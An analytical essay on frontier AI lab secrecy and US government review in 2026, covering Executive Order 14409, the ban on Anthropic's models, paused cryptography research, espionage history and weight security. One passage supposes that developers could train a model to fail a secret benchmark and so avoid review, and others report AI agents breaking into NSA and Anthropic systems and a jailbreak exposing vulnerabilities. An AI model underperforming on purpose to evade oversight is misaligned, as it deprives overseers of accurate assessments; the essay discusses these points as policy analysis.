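OpenAI's founders expected early on that it would become less open. In January 2016, a month after they announced OpenAI, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote to the others that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything in the meantime would help them recruit. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

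OpenAI began to withhold its methods mainly because of competition. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of parameters and described the training data. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. In September 2024 OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons.

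Google published the transformer design in 2017, and its rivals built their products on it. In 2022 it disclosed that its PaLM model had 540 billion parameters, but a year later it withheld the size of PaLM 2. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told staff that the company would share its work only after turning it into products. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

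Anthropic gave a different reason. It said in 2023 that it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, because it did not want to speed up the field. The policy also protects its products from imitation, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive matters.

There is no sign that any government asked for this secrecy. Security became a more prominent reason for it in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the software vulnerabilities it could find. By then the labs had been withholding their training methods for at least three years, so officials who wanted to keep those methods from China had little more to request.

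### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, setting up a review of AI models before their release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

Under the order, the director of the NSA consults other officials and decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model, and can help officials choose those partners. This is meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. The order also calls for officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such models.

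Developers take part voluntarily, and Trump's order includes a statement that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. In May he had declined to sign a draft that would have given the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have made the review compulsory, because the order relies on no existing statute that would allow it and Congress has not passed a new one.

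The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework. They reportedly finished it in early August, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, but had still not published it by mid-October. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether a company that joined could still share its models with foreign governments. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

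Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American benchmark with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting AI by risk are public. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, so European developers can work out in advance whether the strictest duties apply. The American benchmark probably measures danger better than a count of operations does, but a company has to ask the NSA for the result.

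The United States already had a more open way to test models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department unit that tests them before release by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that wanted to build on this arrangement without new powers. CAISI has published some of its findings, including security weaknesses in Chinese models. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office praises this public work and cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that the White House was reining in the unit as national security concerns grew. Giving the main decision to the NSA moved the testing of American models from a civilian body that published some of its results to an intelligence agency that rarely publishes its own.

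### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power when it told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its models. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that the ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners, including the NSA. Anthropic said it could comply only by suspending access for every customer, presumably because it couldn't quickly check each user's nationality. Both models returned on 1 July.

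The department relied on its export control powers, but lawyers disagree about whether these cover a model that customers use remotely. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, a Biden administration rule would have put model weights on the list of controlled exports, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. As a result, officials a year later had no listed category for the models and had to rely on a more doubtful argument about what foreigners might learn from using them.

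Officials did not publish detailed evidence for the ban. According to Anthropic, as reported by Tom's Hardware, the letter did not specify the concern and officials described it only orally. They mentioned a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that might let Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow, that it had revealed only a few minor, known bugs, and that rival models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved the same way.

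A more alarming explanation for the ban soon circulated. At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Social media users took this to mean that an AI had hacked the NSA. SAN corrected them, explaining that Warner was arguing for compulsory testing before release. Tom's Hardware describes the episode as a test by a "red team", a group that attacks its own organisation's systems to find their weaknesses, and suggests that the result explains the ban. That is plausible, but Tom's Hardware dates the test to 11 June, which SAN gives as the date of the hearing. Rudd's remark also reached the public second-hand, and it concerned Mythos, while the problem officials described to Anthropic concerned Fable.

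The ban limited who could use the two models but did not stop Anthropic from publishing anything. The main thing the government kept secret was its reason for acting.

On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its next models, GPT-5.6, only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration had pressed for this, but there is no public sign that it issued an order. It may not have needed one, since OpenAI's main competitor had just lost two products overnight.

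Critics concluded that the review was not really voluntary. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto licensing regime on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and the Brennan Center (2026) had already suggested that the "chaotic" ban on Fable 5 might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Neither the announcement nor the ban came through the new framework, which officials did not finish until August. They are better evidence of what the administration can do to a company that refuses a request than of how the review works.

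### Warnings about cryptography

The best-documented request to stop research concerns cryptography. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help to break encryption. VandeHei reports that they had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration then asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and finish it.

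Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report of 6 December, gives approximate dates for the pauses from two unnamed sources. Anthropic's research had been in a "holding pattern" since October, according to one of them, and Google's nearly stopped in November. Both sources said that OpenAI had paused too. VandeHei was less certain that every company had agreed.

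None of this was public until 30 November, when The Information reported OpenAI's pause. Two days later the government told organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the companies' warnings prompted the announcement. VandeHei adds that it came sooner than even the companies had expected.

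Officials described the danger inconsistently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two notices from 2 December. In one, three federal bodies including the NSA said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries a "significant threat" to the encryption of sensitive information. Both statements can be true if the threat is serious but some way off, though readers had no technical details to judge by. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price.

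*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said that while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the new post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

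The companies also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. They did not name any affected algorithm. They said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks. They did not mention a pause, but they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Their endorsement of this argument suggests that they did not want to stop.

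The following day Reuters reported that the NSA was considering lasting restrictions and had shared its proposals with AI companies. People in the industry might need a government security clearance for sensitive work on cryptography. Companies might have to limit how far their customers could use AI to find weaknesses in encryption, and show the NSA any significant code-breaking result before anyone else saw it. The last proposal resembles the review of cryptography papers that began in 1981, but that review was voluntary.

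Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant these proposals as formal rules, or who would enforce them. The government often requires clearances for private employees who work on government secrets, but has rarely required them for theoretical science. One source said some foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the government's role on a podcast that day. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide "who sees what when". He described encryption as something of a special case, so he was not conceding officials the same power over OpenAI's other research.

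### The NSA's denial

On 8 December the NSA publicly denied that it was holding AI back, saying that press reports were wrong and that it was "not slowing down advances in technology", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quotes the agency as saying that foreign intelligence services were targeting the labs' "models, research, and people". The agency said it was working with the labs to defend against this while also advancing research that improved national security. It said this would let American companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence".

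This is the agency's only on-the-record account, whereas the reports of a pause rest largely on anonymous sources, and different newspapers may have relied on the same few people. In their joint statement of 5 December, the companies also wrote of close cooperation and did not complain of an order to stop, which fits the NSA's description.

But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. When Reuters asked OpenAI about the pause, the company did not deny it and referred the reporters to the joint statement, which did not address the question. The simplest way to reconcile the accounts is that the NSA asked for a pause in one small field and does not regard that as slowing AI. If so, its denial is accurate about AI as a whole but does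 not contradict the reports about cryptography.

### Voluntary, conditional or compelled

In the table, a measure is voluntary if the company could refuse it without obvious consequences, and compelled if the company faced a legal order. It is conditional if the company accepted it to keep something it needs, such as permission to sell its next model or the goodwill of officials. The conditional grades are judgements, because the companies have not said what they expected to happen if they refused.

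| Measure | Grade | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Labs withhold training methods and model details | Voluntary | That they do so, and some of their reasons |
| Government reviews models under Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary on paper, probably conditional in practice | The order, but not the benchmark or the framework |
| Commerce Department bans foreigners from using Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Compelled | The ban and Anthropic's account of it, but no detailed evidence |
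| OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6 | Conditional | That the limit existed and that the government vetted recipients |
| Labs pause cryptography research | Conditional, if the reports are right | Press reports, which the NSA disputes in general terms |
| Anthropic and OpenAI withhold their cryptographic findings | Voluntary, in consultation with the government | That weaknesses exist, but not which algorithms they affect |
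| NSA requires clearances and a first look at results | Under consideration, with no known legal basis | Press reports |

There may be more conditional measures than the table shows. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime. He does not name the models, so some may be the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted in June. He also does not say what would have happened to a company that went ahead anyway.

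### AGI or particular dangers

Nearly all the public evidence suggests that officials are reacting to particular dangerous abilities rather than to AGI. The NSA's threshold concerns cyber capabilities and, as far as the order shows, a model could be superhuman at biology or management without reaching it. In June officials told Anthropic they were concerned about software vulnerabilities, and the autumn's requests were about encryption. An agency that breaks codes and protects government networks would care about these subjects even if it thought AGI was impossible.

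OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematics manuscripts in October, when the NSA was reportedly asking for restraint in cryptography, and there is no sign that anyone asked OpenAI to withhold them. There is also no known measure restricting research on training methods or the use of AI to design better AI. A government trying to control the path to AGI would probably restrict this work first, since self-improvement is the expected route to superintelligence.

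There is also weaker evidence of a broader motive. In June officials restricted entire models, so even customers who wanted help with tax law lost access. The NSA says the labs are building "the most consequential technology of this era" and offers to protect all their research from spies, not just their work on codes. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to lead the task force on "super intelligence". But officials use that term for any AI, so the term does not show what the task force's members believe about AGI.

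The distinction may matter less in practice than it seems to, because the models that are best at finding software flaws tend to be the best at other programming and reasoning too. A threshold for cyber ability will therefore catch most of the leading general-purpose models, and officials could end up reviewing every step towards AGI without having decided to. If the NSA also delayed a model that was far ahead in scientific research but reliably refused to help with hacking or code-breaking, its concern would have to be wider than cyber capabilities.

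### The argument over confidentiality

The administration has not explained why it keeps the framework secret, and VandeHei, who is broadly sympathetic to it, says the reason is "not entirely clear". It has given general reasons for confidentiality. Executive Order 14409 makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Companies that hand over an unreleased model also want the government to keep it confidential. The NSA says that foreign spies are after the labs' research. Clayton wrote on 5 December that cooperation between the companies and the government was "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security".

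Cryptography is the strongest example for this case. Someone who learned exactly which mathematics was weak could start working on an attack, while banks and governments would need months or years to replace their systems. Even Anthropic and OpenAI do not expect to finish moving to the new standards until the first half of 2027. Officials also had to warn the public without causing panic, which was difficult, as shown by the fall in bitcoin's price after a vague announcement.

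Another reason to keep the benchmark secret is that developers who knew the questions could train a model to fail them and so avoid the review. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may still learn how its own model was assessed.

The critics' objections apply mainly to secrecy about the rules. Investors and smaller companies cannot plan for a framework they have not read. Many of the labs' engineers have no security clearance and may not be allowed to know what test their own model has to pass. The James Madison Institute warns that a choke point designed with good intentions becomes a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. Secrecy makes such misuse harder to detect, because outsiders could not tell whether officials had delayed a model for political reasons or because it was dangerous. The Pentagon's Super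 Intelligence Office also no longer lists most of its senior posts, which makes it harder to find out who is responsible.

Some critics also think restricting the research will fail. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

The reasons for hiding test questions and cryptographic methods do not apply to the framework's terms. Officials could publish which kinds of model the review covers, how long it may take, who decides and how a company can appeal, without revealing any weaknesses. The EU publishes such rules, and the NSA's 1981 review scheme had a known appeals committee even though the agency could not always explain its objections.

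## Does secrecy protect a lead, and what does it cost?

Secrecy can protect a lead in AI, but probably for months rather than years. Spies may steal a secret, a rival may work it out from a product on sale, or another lab may discover the same thing independently. Independent discovery has become more likely now that several companies have models that can do original research. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each used AI to refute the same famous conjecture in computer science.

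### What the Soviet spies gained

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. According to Ord, historians often estimate that spying sped up the Soviet programme by one to two years. On that estimate, the American lead would have been five or six years without spying, which cut it by between a fifth and a third.

The higher estimate comes from Richard Rhodes, a historian of the atomic bomb. His main evidence is that spies told Moscow in March 1943 that a reactor could make plutonium for a bomb. The Soviets would otherwise have learned this in August 1945, when the US government published the Smyth Report.

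The spies also supplied a great deal of detail. In 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, noted that the latest documents he had reviewed came to about 3,000 pages. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who went to Los Alamos with the British team, handed over detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. John Cairncross, a British minister's private secretary, had sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists learned of its findings. Soviet recruiters seldom offered scientists money and instead appealed to the good of the world, at a time when the Soviet Union was an ally.

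Ord concludes that a modern AI lab with security as good as Los Alamos's would still lose its key ideas between about two months and two years after each breakthrough. A lab that planned to build powerful AI first and make it safe afterwards might therefore have no lead left for the safety work.

He also considers the objection that only the Soviets spied so successfully, and that they could draw on networks of communist sympathisers that no country has today. He replies that a belief in open technology might now motivate people to leak in the same way. His range comes from a few wartime leaks, so it is a rough guide at best.

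### Weights and conversations

A model's weights are easier to guard than the ideas behind them, because they form a very large file that a company can keep on a few machines. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy it, which would give security staff time to notice.

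A 2024 RAND Corporation study listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. It set out five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The study found that labs may need government help to protect their weights from determined states.

Methods are much harder to protect because people can share them in conversation, which limits on network traffic can't prevent. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) cites lab researchers who said that one expert could explain some algorithmic ideas to another in ten minutes, and that a single such idea might let a rival train a frontier model ten times more efficiently.

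Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, claim that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, and a former defence official with long experience of counter-espionage gave them the same assessment. A former OpenAI researcher said that the company's managers left two security flaws unfixed for months. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. The public evidence includes the case of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese companies.

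This evidence shows that labs have had serious weaknesses and that some secrets have reached China, but not that spies are inside every lab. Outsiders cannot check the anonymous interviews. Harris and Harris go further and advise readers to assume that China's government knows all the American labs' algorithmic secrets and has passed them to Chinese companies. They admit that they have no specific information about which companies received the secrets.

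Two incidents in October 2026 exposed weaknesses, but no theft of weights has been disclosed. One, reported by TechSpot, was the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. Such a device could capture plans and methods, which a well-guarded data centre does not protect.

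In the other incident, the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said that Cathedral had overstated the risk and that the agents had not reached model weights, source code or conversations. Still, Cathedral got into Anthropic's systems without a state's resources.

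### What a product gives away

Ord thinks one of the most important secrets of the war was simply that an atomic bomb would work. He compares the decision to fund one to an auction in which every bidder pays but only the winner gets the prize, so bidding is much safer once a government knows that the prize exists. An AI company similarly reveals that something is possible whenever it releases a product.

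Rivals can also learn from a model's answers. To "distil" a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the replies and trains another model to give similar ones. The developer doesn't need the first model's weights or training method. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

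People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters in November that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has an interest in its answer, since the official's view supports tighter restrictions and the other view gives Chinese engineers more credit.

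The second answer fits the public evidence better. Distillation can pass on a model's abilities, but it does not teach a developer how to train more efficiently. DeepSeek achieved that with three fairly simple techniques, which it published and which Harris and Harris credit with a more than tenfold gain in efficiency. The scale of the distillation is also a reason to doubt that China already has everything, because a company with a copy of the best American weights would have much less need to collect the model's answers.

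Hiding the training method does not prevent distillation. To guard against it, a lab can hide its model's reasoning, block suspicious customers or keep the model off the market, though keeping it off the market means losing revenue that pays for research. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model, but DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched o1 about four months later.

A state AGI project could avoid distillation by never selling access to its models. It would then need public money to replace revenue from customers, and its rivals could still steal its methods or discover them independently.

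### When two labs find the same thing

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in which a computer has to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. It held that the work must grow exponentially with the number of values.

Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). Anthropic said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, ten days before OpenAI published. OpenAI could not have kept a lead over Anthropic by staying silent. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

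The two discoveries may have been less independent than they look, because rumours travel between labs and knowing that a problem has an answer makes it easier to solve. But both companies had models that could find the result.

In a second example, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in encryption. The companies are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders cannot work out how long either was ahead.

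The companies kept the work secret for some months, but outsiders were speculating about it before the first press reports. On 28 November, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, described speculation that the labs had cryptography results too dangerous to publish, but suspected they had none. A week later, the two companies confirmed they were withholding such findings.

A simple calculation shows how independent discovery changes the value of security. Suppose spies would take a year on average to steal a method, about the middle of Ord's range, and each rival has a constant monthly chance of finding it independently. The lead ends when the first rival gets the method by either route.

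| Rivals | Average lead if spies can steal the method | Average lead with perfect security |
|---|---|---|
| One, which would need five years to find it | 10 months | 5 years |
| Three, which would each need one year | 3 months | 4 months |

In the first case, stopping the spies adds more than four years to the lead. GCHQ was in a similar position when it kept public-key cryptography to itself for two to six years, while few people were working on the problem. In the second case, perfect security adds only one month. Frontier AI is closer to the second case for ideas that a strong model can find, at least among the leading American labs.

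Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and might need longer to reproduce a result, so secrecy may protect a lead over them for longer than it would protect a lead over a competitor in San Francisco. That extra time depends on American labs not publishing the result and on Chinese labs not already having a comparable model. Neither condition is likely to last for years.

### What secrecy does to research

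President Reagan's policy on university research was based on a 1982 study by a National Academy of Sciences panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The Corson report preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy, on the grounds that the United States would stay ahead by doing better research and that open communication improved research.

The panel still accepted limits on unclassified university work, but only if the work met four conditions. The field had to be moving quickly from basic science to application. The work had to have identifiable military uses or involve production techniques with both civilian and military uses. The information had to offer the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit. And the United States had to be the only source, or any friendly countries that also had the information had to protect it equally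 well.

A new method for training frontier models would meet the first condition and perhaps the next two. It would fail the last as soon as a Chinese lab found or published an equivalent. So by the Corson panel's standard, the case for secrecy can expire within months, but a classification order or export rule may stay in force for years.

Restrictions also reduce the number of people who can do the work. A senior researcher at one lab told Harris and Harris that well over half of its frontier researchers were born abroad. Many would struggle to get a security clearance, and some would refuse to work under surveillance at a remote site. Harris and Harris favour much tighter security but accept that it slows research, and that falling behind China for this reason would be as bad as losing the lead to spies.

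Secrecy also hinders safety research. Outsiders can often find faults that designers miss, as Matt Blaze did with the NSA's Clipper chip. Anthropic and OpenAI make the same point about cryptography, where "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". When a lab hides how it trained a model, outside researchers have to test the model's behaviour without knowing what caused it.

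Rival states may also find it harder to help each other avoid accidents. Hatz describes a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with Russia and China. More complex technologies required closer cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The problem may be severe for frontier AI safety methods, since a technique for controlling a model can reveal how the model works.

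### Officials who do not know

Zaidi and Dafoe argue in their 2021 study of the Baruch Plan that secrecy damages deliberation and trust. According to Hatz, they list excessive secrecy among the reasons that support for international control of atomic energy faded after the war.

Secrecy can hide a weapons programme from officials in the same government, as it did with Harry Truman. As a senator in 1943, he led a committee investigating waste in war production and began asking about a huge plutonium plant in Washington State. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he agreed. He received a full briefing on the atomic bomb only in April 1945, after he had become president, and the United States used it less than four months later. Secrecy had kept him from checking the spending as a senator, and it left him little time as president to think about the weapon he controlled.

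A secret AI project would raise similar problems, and people inside it would probably notice danger first. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that a state AGI project give technical staff a way to object to decisions, with a representative to speak for anyone who wants to remain anonymous. She also wants Congress to give an expert board the power to refuse new training runs. These measures could replace some of the scrutiny that journalists and outside scientists provide, but only if the board could see everything and was willing to refuse runs.

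Company secrecy can leave officials uninformed too. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that labs were trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. The NSA now examines unreleased models, so it probably knows much more than it did in 2025, but most members of Congress have no such access.

Vague disclosure, such as the government's December warning about encryption, causes problems of its own. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people panic without solid information, and that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. He also wants the government's spokesman to be NIST, the civilian agency that sets encryption standards, rather than the NSA.

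### Rivals who assume the worst

The Soviet Union hid how few long-range missiles it had in the late 1950s, while its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted about them. Many American officials feared a "missile gap" and pressed for a rapid build-up. *Are you really in a race?* points out that the Soviets had decided in 1958 against a build-up of their own. American satellites revealed in 1961 how small the Soviet force was, but by then the United States was well on the way to building a much larger one.

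Soviet secrecy thus hid a weakness and helped to provoke a stronger rival. A Chinese government that hid a modest AGI programme could make the same mistake, and so could an American government that classified its AI plans, because rivals cannot easily tell whether secrecy hides an all-out effort or just a committee.

Secrecy can sometimes avoid alarming a rival, but only if it leaves no gap like the absence of fission papers that Georgy Flerov noticed in physics journals.

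### Goldwasser's argument and a reply

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, supports disclosing discoveries carefully but opposes slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that labs should tell the government and cryptographers about a dangerous weakness, and withhold details while engineers work on a repair. She opposes slowing research because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay within one country or a few labs. In her view, an American pause would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery, and it could leave defenders unaware of the weakness.

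Goldwasser's example is a result about lattices that Anthropic published on 30 November. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum encryption, and the company's AI had helped to find a possible attack on certain kinds of them. Because Anthropic published the work, other experts could examine it. Goldwasser reports that the attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size and does not affect encryption based on less structured lattices. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in people trusting cryptography, but anyone with the expertise can check these claims.

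The best reply is that research can help an adversary even if the lab never publishes it. According to VandeHei, American intelligence officials feared that China would steal it, which would be impossible if nobody had built the attack. Sabin reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of unlocking it later. Even a six-month delay would therefore help, because more organisations would have changed their encryption and some of the collected data would be out of date.

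This reply doesn't depend on permanent secrecy, so Goldwasser's point about independent discovery only partly undermines it. But it assumes that American labs are ahead. If a Chinese lab is only weeks behind, a pause delays the defenders almost as much as the attackers.

The two arguments also apply to different kinds of research. Once a lab knows that a cipher is weak and a replacement exists, turning the weakness into an efficient, practical attack adds little to defence and creates something worth stealing. Looking for flaws in the replacement does help defence, because the world is about to depend on it. A pause limited to developing attacks on ciphers already known to be weak would meet most of the intelligence officials' concern. A pause on all cryptographic research would also stop the search for flaws in replacements, and on that point Goldwasser has the better case.

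### Which secrets are worth keeping

Model weights are the best candidates for secrecy. A thief who copies them avoids the entire cost of training, which a rival working independently would have to pay to build a similar model. Hiding them also does the public relatively little harm, since a lab can let outside researchers test a model under supervision without giving them a copy. The protection loses value as rivals catch up, but until then government help with security is probably the most valuable thing officials can offer to preserve a lead.

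It makes sense to protect a few especially valuable training methods for some months. Trying to protect every method would mean monitoring thousands of conversations, excluding many foreign researchers and withholding the methods from safety researchers, and it might delay a rival by only a month or two. Companies will keep many methods secret for commercial reasons anyway. A government that adds its own restrictions should set an end date and check whether a foreign lab has already published something similar.

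How long to keep a dangerous finding secret depends on how long the repair takes. Even Anthropic and OpenAI need until the first half of 2027 to change their own encryption, which is a reason to withhold the method until at least then. The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms that long is weaker, because organisations need them to decide what to replace first. Until officials publish the names, they could share them in confidence with the people responsible for hospitals, banks and power grids.

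The existence of a large AI programme is the hardest of these secrets to keep, and keeping it probably does the most harm. The programme's buildings and electricity use would attract attention. A rival that found it would wonder what else was hidden, and a legislature that didn't know about it couldn't oversee it. A government could announce the programme's purpose, its total budget and who runs it while still keeping the model's weights secret.
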